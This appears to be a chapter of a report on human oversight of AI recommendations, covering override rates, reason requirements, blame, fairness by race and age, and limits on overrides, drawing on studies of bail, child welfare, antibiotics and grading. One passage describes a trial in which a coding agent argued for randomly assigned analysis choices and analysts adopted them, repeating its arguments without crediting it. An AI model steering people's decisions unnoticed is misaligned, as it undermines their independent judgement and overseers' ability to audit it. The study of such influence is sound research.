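Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter" that weakens the AI's proposals, but their data support this only partly. Accepted offers made with the AI's help were worth almost as much when players could revise them (3.20 on average) as when they could not (3.29), with about 160 offers in each group. The gap was larger for offers that players composed without help, which were worth 2.68 in the games with revisable advice and 3.11 in those with delegation. So it is not clear that players' edits made the AI's offers worse.

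### Editing an agent's work or sending it back

When an AI agent writes code or a report, the reviewer can fix it herself (substitution) or veto it and return it with comments for another attempt.

The best figures on how often people do each come from a developer describing its own project. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper by the makers of an AI model for research and engineering, analyses 769 task records from 56 people who worked on it. In 354 tasks, somebody substantially revised the agent's main output:

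| Who made the revisions | Share of the 354 tasks |
|---|---|
| The AI, after human feedback | 75.4% |
| A person, directly | 19.2% |

The remaining 5% or so fall into neither group. People also rarely did the work themselves when an agent got stuck. Among 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty, they added context or clarified the request in 35% and diagnosed the problem or changed the method in another 35%. They edited part of the work in 3% and took it over in fewer than 1%.

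These are participants' own reports about a product they were building, and they had to recall the most serious difficulty in each task. People who develop AI agents are also likely to be unusually skilled at instructing them and unusually willing to do so. People at a law firm or a hospital might edit directly far more often.

*Atria Dawn* doesn't compare the quality of work that people edited with that of work they returned, so it doesn't show which is better. Reviewers who return work have to supply only the missing fact and can leave the rest to the system, much as they do when they change a forecast input. But the agent may misunderstand the comment or break something that was right, and the reviewer has to check the whole output again. If a contract has a wrong date, correcting it by hand is surely quicker. To find out when each method works better, a company could randomly assign similar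 drafts to be edited or returned, then compare the remaining errors and the time taken.

The override rate for agents also depends heavily on what counts as an override. Participants discarded 1% of the main outputs and used another 3% only for ideas, which gives an override rate of about 4%. The rate would be much higher if it included the 56% of outputs that were substantially revised before use.

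## Does having to give reasons change what reviewers decide?

Requiring reviewers to give reasons can change what they decide before anyone reads the reasons. Writing an explanation takes effort, and signing it makes the reviewer easier to blame. Both effects depend on whether reviewers must explain an approval, a veto or a substitution.

### Three rules and where they push

An organisation can ask for reasons only when a reviewer overrides the AI, only when she approves its recommendation, or in both cases. Suppose a loan officer thinks there is a probability *p* that a recommended refusal is wrong. Approving a wrong recommendation would cost her *b*, and overriding a right one would cost her *c*. These resemble the costs behind break-even precision, except that they are now the officer's own, including any blame. If writing a reason costs her *k* in effort, she overrides when *p* is above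 these thresholds:

| Reasons required for | Threshold for overriding | Example: *b* = *c* = 10, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither response | *c*/(*b* + *c*) | 50% |
| Overrides only | (*c* + *k*)/(*b* + *c*) | 60% |
| Approvals only | (*c* − *k*)/(*b* + *c*) | 40% |
| Both | *c*/(*b* + *c*) | 50% |

An officer who must explain only her overrides will approve some recommended refusals that she thinks are probably wrong, while one who must explain only her approvals will override some that she thinks are probably right. Requiring reasons for both doesn't change how sure an officer must be that a refusal is wrong before she overrides it, provided the two explanations take equal effort. If "agree" counts as a reason for approving while an override needs a full paragraph, the rule in effect requires reasons only for overrides.

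Blame can raise the threshold further. An officer who approved a bad refusal can say that she followed the system, but if she overrode a good one, her signed reasons for the mistake are on file. If half the blame for wrong approvals shifts to the software, *b* falls from 10 to 5, and the threshold rises to 67% when overrides need no written reason and to 80% when they do.

This model assumes that writing has no effect on *p*. But having to write something may lead the officer to check the file more carefully and find that her first impression was wrong. Moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Better checking can reduce both, so a study of reason requirements has to measure what happens to right recommendations as well as wrong ones.

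(Some rules depend on the outcome instead, like Arizona's for denials of care.)

### The Home Office's case tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends cases and actions to immigration enforcement staff. In November 2024 the Guardian reported on manuals and impact assessments that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained through freedom of information requests. According to the group, officials who reject a recommendation about returning someone to their home country must explain why in writing and tick boxes for the reasons, while those who accept it only have to click a button.

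Privacy International fears that this encourages rubber-stamping. The Home Office describes IPIC as a rules-based workflow tool and says that a caseworker reviews every recommendation on its individual merits. Both could be right, since caseworkers may have to review each case and still find it easier to accept the recommendation than to reject it.

The published material doesn't show how often officials override IPIC, or how often they would if the rule were different. It therefore supports a concern about incentives but isn't evidence that the rule has caused wrong decisions. There is also a reasonable case for asking staff why they reject a recommendation. Their answers can reveal faults in the tool, and having to give a reason may discourage overrides based on a hunch or prejudice.

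The log explains only disagreements, which is a drawback because any missed errors would be among the approvals. The Guardian also reported that people aren't specifically told the tool is involved in their case, so they are less likely to point out its mistakes.

### Doctors who had to justify antibiotics

The best-known trial of a reason requirement tested the same kind of one-sided rule and had good results. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. It looked at visits for respiratory infections such as colds, for which guidelines advise against antibiotics. The software used fixed rules rather than a learned model.

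The trial randomly assigned practices to receive none, some or all of three interventions for 18 months. The first suggested other treatments when a clinician ordered an antibiotic. The second, called *accountable justification*, prompted the clinician to type a reason for the order, which appeared in the patient's record. If the clinician left the box empty, a note that no justification had been given appeared instead. Clinicians could avoid either entry by cancelling the order. The third sent clinicians emails comparing their prescribing with that of their best-performing peers.

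| Practices | Inappropriate prescribing before | After 18 months | Fall beyond that in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not statistically significant) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Prescribing also fell in the control group, by 11 points, perhaps because those clinicians had also received training and knew that researchers were watching them. Without a control group, a hospital that introduced the requirement would have attributed the whole 18-point fall to it.

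In a follow-up published in 2017, Linder and colleagues counted prescriptions for a year after the interventions stopped. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the practices that had required a justification, while it fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control group. (The starting figures differ slightly from the trial's.) The gap shrank from about eight percentage points to less than two. Most of the benefit seems to have depended on the requirement staying in place, which suggests that it discouraged inappropriate prescriptions without changing the doctors' habits for long.

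The trial is encouraging if recommendations are nearly always right. The researchers counted only visits where the guidelines advised against antibiotics, so each prescription they prevented was an error by that standard. They did not test whether doctors could still recognise an unusual patient who needed the drug. If IPIC's recommendations are often wrong, a rule that makes officials reject fewer of them could do harm, even though the same effect helped patients in the trial.

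### Reasons for both responses

In a more recent experiment, reviewers had to explain both their approvals and their rejections. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, ran it in a data science course at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to draft a short research proposal, and then the language model GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions to each draft. Four were sound. The researchers had designed the other four to contain different flaws:

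- a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references;
- an irrelevant data source;
- an illogical interpretation of possible results;
- a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion and another 65 to do the same and write a brief reason each time. One student in the second group didn't finish. Everyone saw a warning on the screen that AI content can include mistakes.

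In the report's terms, rejecting a suggestion is a veto, because the student's original text stays as it was. These are the results, with veto precision calculated from the average acceptance rates:

| | No reasons | Reasons for every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Catch rate | 35% | 59% |
| False-veto rate | 19% | 14% |
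| Veto precision | 65% | 81% |

Students who had to give reasons accepted significantly fewer of all four kinds of flawed suggestion. The difference for sound suggestions could easily be due to chance. If the requirement had only made students more reluctant to accept suggestions, they would have rejected more sound ones too. The requirement seems to have improved their judgement, an effect that the simple threshold model leaves out.

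But Tao and colleagues didn't test a rule that requires reasons for one decision but not the other, so their results don't show that the Home Office's caseworkers would choose better if they had to explain their approvals.

Asking students to decide on each suggestion separately made little difference on its own. In a third group, students could accept the whole list at once, as in many commercial writing tools, and 32% did. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion but gave no reasons, 31% accepted all eight. Among those who also had to give reasons, 16% did, although the difference between 31% and 16% isn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

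Tao and colleagues conclude that having to articulate a reason helped, rather than the extra clicks, though they are more cautious when discussing the study's limits. Students who gave reasons and didn't simply accept everything took a median of 297 seconds over the eight decisions, compared with 121 seconds for similar students in the other group, or roughly 22 extra seconds per suggestion. The extra time alone might have helped, or students might have taken the request for reasons as a hint that some suggestions were bad. Having students write something unrelated to the quality of the suggestions would help separate these explanations.

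The students also faced far more errors than most reviewers do. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 suggestions were flawed and the students kept the same catch and false-veto rates. Veto precision would be 17% without reasons and 32% with them. The students would make 764 right decisions without reasons and 833 with them, but accepting every suggestion would give 900. This isn't a forecast, because students would probably reject fewer suggestions if most were good. But it shows that requiring reasons can make reviewers more accurate and still leave them less accurate than the system alone.

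Some of these decisions are also hard to call "right", since a sound suggestion may not suit what a student wants to write. The researchers did not check whether the revised proposals were better. The exercise was also ungraded, so students had little to lose by giving a lazy reason.

### Answering for the right thing

People may also check more carefully because they expect to answer for their decisions, even if they write nothing at the time. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested this with students on a simulated flight task. An automated aid monitored the instruments, but it sometimes missed problems or gave instructions that contradicted the instrument readings.

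Making participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. Making them accountable for something else, such as response speed, did not bring the same benefit. So it may matter a great deal whether a caseworker's manager asks about her mistakes or about how many cases she closed.

The evidence from professionals is more mixed. In an earlier simulator experiment, published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling airline pilots they were accountable made no clear difference. Most of the pilots had probably assumed they were accountable already. Those who felt responsible for how they worked with the automation before the experiment checked it more and made fewer errors. But this is only a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel responsible.

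Money seems to be a weak substitute for having to give reasons. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian news article, describes research from July 2026 by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, with 3,132 participants in five experiments. People answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When they saw deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI, they answered more often, their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. In that experiment people had an incentive to be right, but they may have had no way of finding out that the suggestion was wrong.

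### A recommendation as protection

In the antibiotic trial, doctors had to justify departing from the guideline. A recommendation can protect someone who follows it even if nobody asks for an explanation. Albright studied a change in Kentucky that makes it possible to look for this effect.

Kentucky's bail judges could already see a prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. From June 2011 the state also recommended that they set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate predicted risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. If a recommendation influences judges only by informing them about the defendant, this one should have had no effect, because the judges already had the information. If it also reduces the consequences they face for mistakes, they should have become more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants.

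They did. The analysis proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Compare the change in bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, whose recommendation stayed the same. Lenient decisions rose by about 50%.
2. Compare defendants just below the cut-off for high risk with those just above it, before and after the change. For these marginal cases, the rise was about 40%.
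3. Allow for judges who had ignored the predictions until the new policy required them to consider them. The estimates above would otherwise include the effect of seeing a prediction for the first time.

For the third step, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk. Defendants on either side had the same recommendation but different risk labels, so a jump in bail decisions there shows that judges were using the labels. Comparing the jumps before and after June 2011 suggests that judges had already used the labels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

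Albright also examined defendants who were accused of minor offences and had no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from a "low risk" label, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

The proposed explanation is that a judge who releases someone on the state's recommendation shares the blame if that person commits a crime. She loses that protection if she sets money bail against the recommendation. By the same reasoning, a loan officer who follows a recommendation to approve would face less blame if the approval turned out to be a mistake.

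The evidence is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought it expressed what the legislature wanted, or because it changed their view of how much risk is acceptable. Effort may also have contributed. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study describes the law as letting judges depart from the new default if they gave a reason, which could be brief. Kentucky may therefore have introduced a small reason requirement for overrides along with the recommendation. If so, the estimated effect includes the effects of both.

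Recommendations also seem to have affected decisions by American immigration officials. Albright cites a 2024 study by Hausman, which found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement released 50% fewer people after its software stopped recommending release. The software's predictions changed at the same time, so the study can't separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the predictions as well as the Kentucky study can.

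Protection from blame can also make judges harsher. Judges facing election reportedly followed detention recommendations more often, with little change in misconduct. If the additional people detained had been dangerous, misconduct should have fallen noticeably. An elected judge has good reason to worry that a defendant she releases will make the news, and a recommendation to detain gives her an easy justification for jailing him. This evidence is only suggestive, though, without a comparison of otherwise similar judges and defendants.

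The direction of the recommendation matters more than whether there is one. Kentucky's default made it safer for judges to release people, but a default of detention could make it safer to jail them. An official who had to explain only her departures from that default would have a second reason not to release people, because each release would require an explanation.

### Whether a reason shows independent judgement

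A bank may keep a record of its officers' reasons to show a regulator that the officers think for themselves. Two of the studies from autumn 2026 suggest that such records are weaker evidence of this than they seem.

The students' reasons often had little substance. The most common justification for accepting a flawed suggestion was vague approval, such as "worth adding". Some students gave the same reason, "Not really necessary", for rejecting every flawed suggestion. Those who accepted all eight usually gave short, superficial reasons.

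Even some correct decisions rested on a mistake. Among the students who rejected the made-up theory, 24 said that it was irrelevant to their proposal or contradicted it, and 18 of them raised no other objection. Only 14 responses raised a factual problem. Tao and colleagues point out that some students seemed to think a proposal should never mention a counterargument, which would lead them to reject good suggestions in other cases. All these students count as equally successful if vetoes are scored only as right or wrong.

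A fluent, relevant reason can be misleading in a different way. In Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, 50 professional analysts worked with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Their task was to decide whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme. They had to make four choices about the analysis:

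- how to measure the farms' productivity, for example by yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost;
- how to compare farms that had received advice with those that had not;
- whether to assess all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme;
- how to weight the data.

For each choice, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent made the best honest case for that option. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, it was told not to distort the data and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

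The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the figure for each choice: 92% for the productivity measure, 90% for weighting, 82% for the comparison method and 81% for which farms to include.

These percentages include people who would have picked the same option anyway. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's preference raised the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points. This would happen if, for example, 72 of every 100 choices followed the agent's randomly assigned preference, while the other 28 were settled in advance and matched it half the time, for a total of 72 + 14 = 86 matches.

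Mediafax reports that analysts who had taken a side before the agent argued its case switched in 60% of cases when it favoured the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. Recording these analysts' first opinions would have made the agent's influence visible, but would not have protected them from it.

After the task, the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices. 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Yet they remembered most of their decisions accurately. Just over half of those who answered the final questionnaire thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. According to OBOZ.UA, the agent influenced this group about as much as it influenced those who said it had led.

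An auditor reading these answers would have found informed, defensible reasons and little sign that a coin flip had determined most of the choices. Such reasons are evidence that a good argument for the decision exists, but not that the analyst thought of it, compared it with the alternative, or would have chosen differently if it had been weaker.

Some overlap is likely even without copying, because there may be only a few good arguments for measuring yield per hectare, and two analysts who choose that option could both think of them. Adopting someone else's argument isn't necessarily a failure either. TecnoAndroid fairly objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument isn't the same as giving up one's autonomy. An analyst may have understood the agent's case, checked it and agreed. But an analyst who skimmed it and went along would write much the same note, which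 makes it hard for an auditor to tell the two apart.

The trial also has no wrong recommendations in the sense used for veto precision, because both options were defensible every time. It therefore doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted errors. The agent's leanings had a weaker effect on the final policy recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. The overall estimate for the final recommendation was 17 points and not statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.069). By then the analysts had numerical results and a target to compare them with, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's opinion alone. The agent may still have influenced the recommendation indirectly, since its leanings had shaped the analysis behind those results. In an exploratory calculation, predictions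 based only on the agent's four assigned preferences were right for 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

Other limits make it hard to apply the 86% to ordinary work. The trial covered one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers strengthened the agent's preferences to make the effect measurable. Another 11 analysts chose to work without the agent. Six of them made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it, but the 11 had less experience on average, so this doesn't show that the agent prevented errors. The researchers also collected the reasons after the decisions, so the trial doesn't show whether analysts would have followed the agent less if they had known they would have to justify each choice.

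Reasons are more convincing evidence when they contain something the AI didn't supply. One student rejected the made-up theory because it "cannot be verified and the journal name itself sounds fabricated". A loan officer might write that she had called the applicant's employer and learned that the job ends in March. An auditor can check that, and the officer could not have found it in the software's explanation. A note that existing debts take up half the applicant's income, like the one in the first loan example, is much weaker evidence if the software had already displayed that information.

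Shared AI advice can also make agreement between organisations look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose teams at three organisations must choose between two equally defensible methods. If they chose independently and each option were equally likely, all three would agree 25% of the time. If their AI agents all recommended the same method and each team independently followed that advice 86% of the time, they would agree about 64% of the time (0.86³ + 0.14³). Each team could give a sound reason without mentioning the AI, and a reader might take their agreement as evidence that the method is better.

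## Do overrides make decisions fairer?

Overrides can change how equally a process treats two groups without changing its accuracy. The effect depends on the direction of the overrides for each group, which neither the override rate nor veto precision measures.

Suppose an AI system handles loan applications from two groups of 100 people (the figures are invented). In each group, 50 applicants would repay. The AI recommends 50 loans and 50 refusals in each group, and 10 of each are wrong. A loan officer overrides 10 recommendations per group, and half of her overrides are right. In group A she only turns refusals into loans, and in group B she only turns loans into refusals:

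| | AI alone, either group | Group A after overrides | Group B after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans granted | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Right decisions | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Refusals of people who would repay | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 15 of 50 |

Her override rate is 10% and her veto precision is 50% in both groups. But group A now gets 20 more loans than group B, and people who would repay are three times as likely to be refused in group B as in group A.

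The table contains two common measures of fairness. *Statistical parity*, in the first row, compares how often each group gets a given decision. The last row compares error rates. A third measure compares how often the reviewer overrides the AI for people in each group who have the same score or recommendation. The loan officer fails all three tests, but in real data a reviewer can pass one and fail another.

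### Racial gaps at the child-abuse hotline

The best-known evidence that overrides narrow a racial gap comes from Allegheny County's child welfare hotline. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The tool never decides alone, so they assumed that every child with a score of 15 or more would be investigated. They used corrected scores because a software fault had made some of the originals wrong. The "high risk" label starts at 15, and the rule would have led to about as many investigations as actually took place.

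After the researchers had written the paper, the county sent them a corrected dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations. The last column gives the new gaps:

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap (points) | Gap in corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
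| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Tool alone | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 | 7.1 |

In both datasets, the workers' gap was less than half the tool's. A cut-off of 15 makes the tool look worse than most other cut-offs would, but the workers had the smaller gap at every cut-off from 10 to 20. However, the gap in the corrected data had barely changed from the workers' earlier decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues reached the same two conclusions in a 2022 extension of their study of the hotline. So the workers mostly stopped the tool from widening the gap.

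This doesn't show that they corrected a bias in individual cases, because overrides tend to shrink a gap automatically. Suppose reviewers override a share *a* of the recommendations to investigate and a share *b* of the recommendations not to, and these shares are the same for both races. Then

$$\text{gap after overrides} = (1 - a - b) \times \text{gap before}$$

A worker who ignored the tool and decided by coin toss would have *a* = *b* = ½, which would remove the gap, but her decisions would be very poor.

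The figures that Cheng and colleagues report make it possible to calculate these shares for each race:

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Tool would investigate, workers did not | 31% | 35% |
| Tool would not investigate, workers did | 45% | 40% |

(The paper's text misprints one of the underlying figures, so the 40% comes from its table of counts.)

This measure leads to the opposite conclusion. Given the same hypothetical recommendation, workers were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child. If they had departed from the tool's recommendations equally often for both races, the gap would have fallen to about 5 points instead of 9.

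However, that comparison may be unfair to the workers, because the tool's two categories are broad. Among children with a score of at least 15, 52% of the Black children and 44% of the white children scored high enough for the "mandatory screen-in" label. Among children scoring below 15, Black children were more often close to the cut-off. The workers may have reacted to these differences in risk rather than to race. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no difference between racial groups in how workers overrode the tool, which supports this explanation.

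Comparing accuracy by race again favours the workers. In the corrected data, the gap in accuracy between Black and white children was 13.6 points for the tool alone and 5.8 points for the workers. This measure counts an investigation as right if the county removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. But an investigation can itself lead to a removal, which makes the measure less reliable because the decision to investigate affects the outcome used to judge it.

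In the original data, the tool was more accurate overall than the workers (51.0% to 46.5%), but in the corrected data the workers were more accurate (50.4% to 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. The finding about the racial gap held after the same correction, so it is more reliable than the finding about accuracy.

Interviews with nine call workers and four supervisors suggest how the gap shrank. Many thought the tool scored families too high if they had long records with public services, which Black families more often have. In one case the score was 20, the maximum, but the child was already in custody and the worker saw no point in an investigation. Five workers said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. One supervisor said the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome". The researchers had shown the staff the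 figures on racial gaps before asking how they made fair decisions, so some answers may be explanations after the fact.

A tool can also make its reviewers fairer. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. The paper suggests that a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children and so rely less on stereotypes. The experiment measured statistical parity within a risk group, and it tested the effect of seeing the score, not of overriding it.

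### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's judges see a risk score when they sentence some people convicted of felonies, and a low score comes with a recommendation for leniency. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), a working paper by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, found that judges were more likely to follow that recommendation for white defendants. This finding uses the third kind of measure, which compares people with the same recommendation.

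The result is less damning when measured by statistical parity. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities had increased across the state, according to *Virginia Judges, 1; Artificial Intelligence, 0*, a Bacon's Rebellion blog post on their working paper. Both findings can be true because the recommendation of leniency covers only some defendants, and judges' unequal response to it may be too small to show up in the total. The abstract of the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), doesn't mention race. The Virginia case is therefore good evidence that judges can apply a tool unevenly, but weak evidence that their overrides widened the racial gap in sentences.

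The published version reports a difference by age. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants tend to get high scores, but judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency. In simulations, if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, fewer people would have gone to prison but young defendants would have received longer sentences. The judges' overrides therefore protected young defendants compared with the tool alone. The Washington Informer nevertheless quotes Stevenson and Doleac as saying that the tool's use disadvantaged young defendants compared with having no tool.

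Whether that protection counts as fairer also depends on how fairness is measured. Someone who thinks people with equal risk should get equal sentences would object that an older defendant goes to prison for longer than a younger one with the same score.

### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky provides the clearest case of overrides that widened a racial gap. Judges became more lenient after the state began recommending no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but Albright found that they overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk.

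The Intercept (2020) quotes Stevenson's explanation that judges read "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black ones. That fits the decisions, though court records can't show how a judge understood the label.

De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of Albright's 2019 analysis gives two causes. Individual judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants, and judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often for everyone. The second cause can produce a gap even if every judge treats the races identically. Suppose two counties each have 100 defendants with a lenient recommendation (the figures are invented):

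| | White defendants | Black defendants | Recommendations followed | Lenient decisions, white | Lenient decisions, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| County 1 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 64 | 16 |
| County 2 | 20 | 80 | 50% | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 65% | 74 | 56 |

The state has an 18-point gap, but an audit of either judge would find nothing wrong. To close this part of the gap, Kentucky would have to get its counties to follow the recommendations at similar rates. The other part would require action on individual judges.

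The Kentucky overrides still look unfair when measured by statistical parity. As Cheng and colleagues describe Albright's results, the judges' decisions with the tool were more racially unequal than both their earlier decisions and the tool's recommendations alone. Comparing error rates might lead to a different conclusion if the judges had private information that justified the extra bail, but selective labels make this hard to check. Overrides can improve both fairness and accuracy, however, since the minority of mid-Atlantic bail judges who outperformed their algorithm did so on both.

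A wider gap also doesn't mean Black defendants were worse off than before. If lenient decisions rose from 40% to 65% for white defendants and from 35% to 50% for Black defendants, both groups would gain while the gap grew from 5 points to 15.

Overrides usually pull decisions back towards what reviewers would have decided alone, which helps explain the opposite results at the hotline and in Kentucky. At the hotline, the tool was much more unequal than the workers, so overrides narrowed the gap. An organisation can therefore get an early indication of whether overrides will narrow the gap by comparing the tool's recommendations with decisions its staff made before the tool arrived. This is only an indication, because in Kentucky decisions were more unequal when judges used the tool than they would have been with either judges or the tool alone.

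### Overrides that leave no record

Comparing override rates by race is reliable only if the log includes all the overrides. In Virginia's bail system, pretrial officers calculate a risk score and can override the resulting recommendation if they justify the override to the court in writing. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across the United States and found that officers also changed recommendations informally by adjusting the inputs.

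For example, the Virginia tool treats a defendant as employed if he works at least 20 hours a week. One officer told Riley that he didn't care whether the person had tax records for the job. A stricter colleague might score the same man as unemployed, which could change the recommendation. The log would record both officers as agreeing with the tool. If officers gave the benefit of the doubt more often to one group, the disparity would be in the recommendations, and a study of formal overrides would miss it.

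### Teachers and harsh grades from an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, PNAS Nexus) describes an experiment on whether reviewers correct an error less when they think an AI made it. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one student exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could work out the right grade. The researchers randomised whether the grade supposedly came from a colleague or an AI, and whether it was too harsh (the work deserved 8) or too lenient (it deserved 2).

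The main outcome was the *grading fairness gap*:

$$\text{grading fairness gap} = |\text{teacher's grade} - \text{fair grade}|$$

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully would have a gap of 0. The gap measures error and doesn't compare groups of students, though some news coverage calls it an "equity gap".

| Average gap | Grade labelled as a colleague's | Grade labelled as an AI's |
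|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the gap for harsh grades by 0.30 points, or 22% of the average under the human label. This estimate comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. The unadjusted difference between the averages is 0.20 points, or 14%. The difference for lenient grades was not statistically significant.

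So when the student deserved a better grade, teachers corrected grades labelled as the AI's less than those labelled as a colleague's. (The news article *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) mistakenly reports that they corrected the AI more.) Averaged over harsh and lenient grades, the gap was about 1.7 under either label, so a measure of overall accuracy would show almost no effect. But a student with an unfairly low grade would have reason to care about the label.

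Goulas and colleagues attribute the result largely to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent and responsible, though they describe this explanation as suggestive. It is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human grader in both scenarios. The teachers also gave these ratings after they had chosen a grade.

The experiment would matter for fairness between groups if an AI graded one group too harshly more often than another. Suppose it took three points too many from 40% of one group's papers and 20% of another's. Without review, the first group would lose 0.6 points more on average. If the errors left after teachers' review matched the averages in the table, that difference would fall by roughly half, to about 0.32 points under the AI label and 0.28 under the human one. Teachers might correct much less of the difference on real papers, which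 don't come with a checklist of correct answers.

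## Who should be allowed to override, when and how often?

An organisation can restrict overrides without banning them by limiting how many a reviewer makes, which cases reach her, what she may choose instead, or whose overrides take effect. Researchers have studied versions of all four limits, though usually in only one setting each.

### Two overrides per machine

*A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese vending machine retailer with more than 59,000 machines and 4,000 products. An AI system decides how much of each product to restock. The researchers randomised whether workers could make no overrides, unlimited overrides, or at most two downward overrides (cuts to the recommended quantity) per machine.

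| Rule | Effect on inventory | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| At most two downward overrides per machine | −1.28% | No harm found |

The limited group achieved about two-thirds of the inventory reduction without losing sales. The lost sales therefore seem to have come from the extra overrides that workers made when they had no limit.

Unrestricted overrides probably cost the retailer more than they saved. Suppose a machine holds goods worth 1,000 yuan and sells 1,000 yuan's worth a week at a 30% margin. A 1.19% fall in sales costs about 3.6 yuan of profit a week. Cutting stock by 1.95% frees 19.5 yuan, which at 10% annual interest saves about 0.04 yuan a week. The stock cut could make up for the lost profit only if it also prevented a lot of waste, such as sandwiches going out of date.

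Zhao and colleagues conclude that the limit led workers to choose better products to override. A worker who wants to cut six products but can cut only two will probably choose the ones she has a reason to cut, such as drinks in a machine beside a school that has just closed for the summer. This is like stopping the sales planner in the earlier example from adding nine hunches to her one well-founded change.

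A limit on overrides improves their average quality only if the worker can tell her good overrides from her bad ones. Otherwise, it only reduces their number. The gains were largest for experienced workers, for products with high incentives and for those in the growth stage, where the car-parts merchants also did best. The experiment tested only one limit, so it doesn't show that two is the best number, or that a limit on upward overrides would work as well.

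Staff may also find a small allowance of overrides easier to accept than a ban. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

### When cases arrive one at a time

A vending machine worker can compare all the products in a machine before she uses her two overrides. A caseworker who sees one family after another has to decide whether to use an override now or save it. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model this choice. Let $W(\tau, k)$ be the expected benefit of having *k* overrides left with $\tau$ cases to go. The caseworker should override if the gain in the current case is at least

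$$W(\tau-1, k) - W(\tau-1, k-1)$$

which is what the override would be worth if she kept it. With two cases to go and one override left, this is simply the average gain she can expect from the last case.

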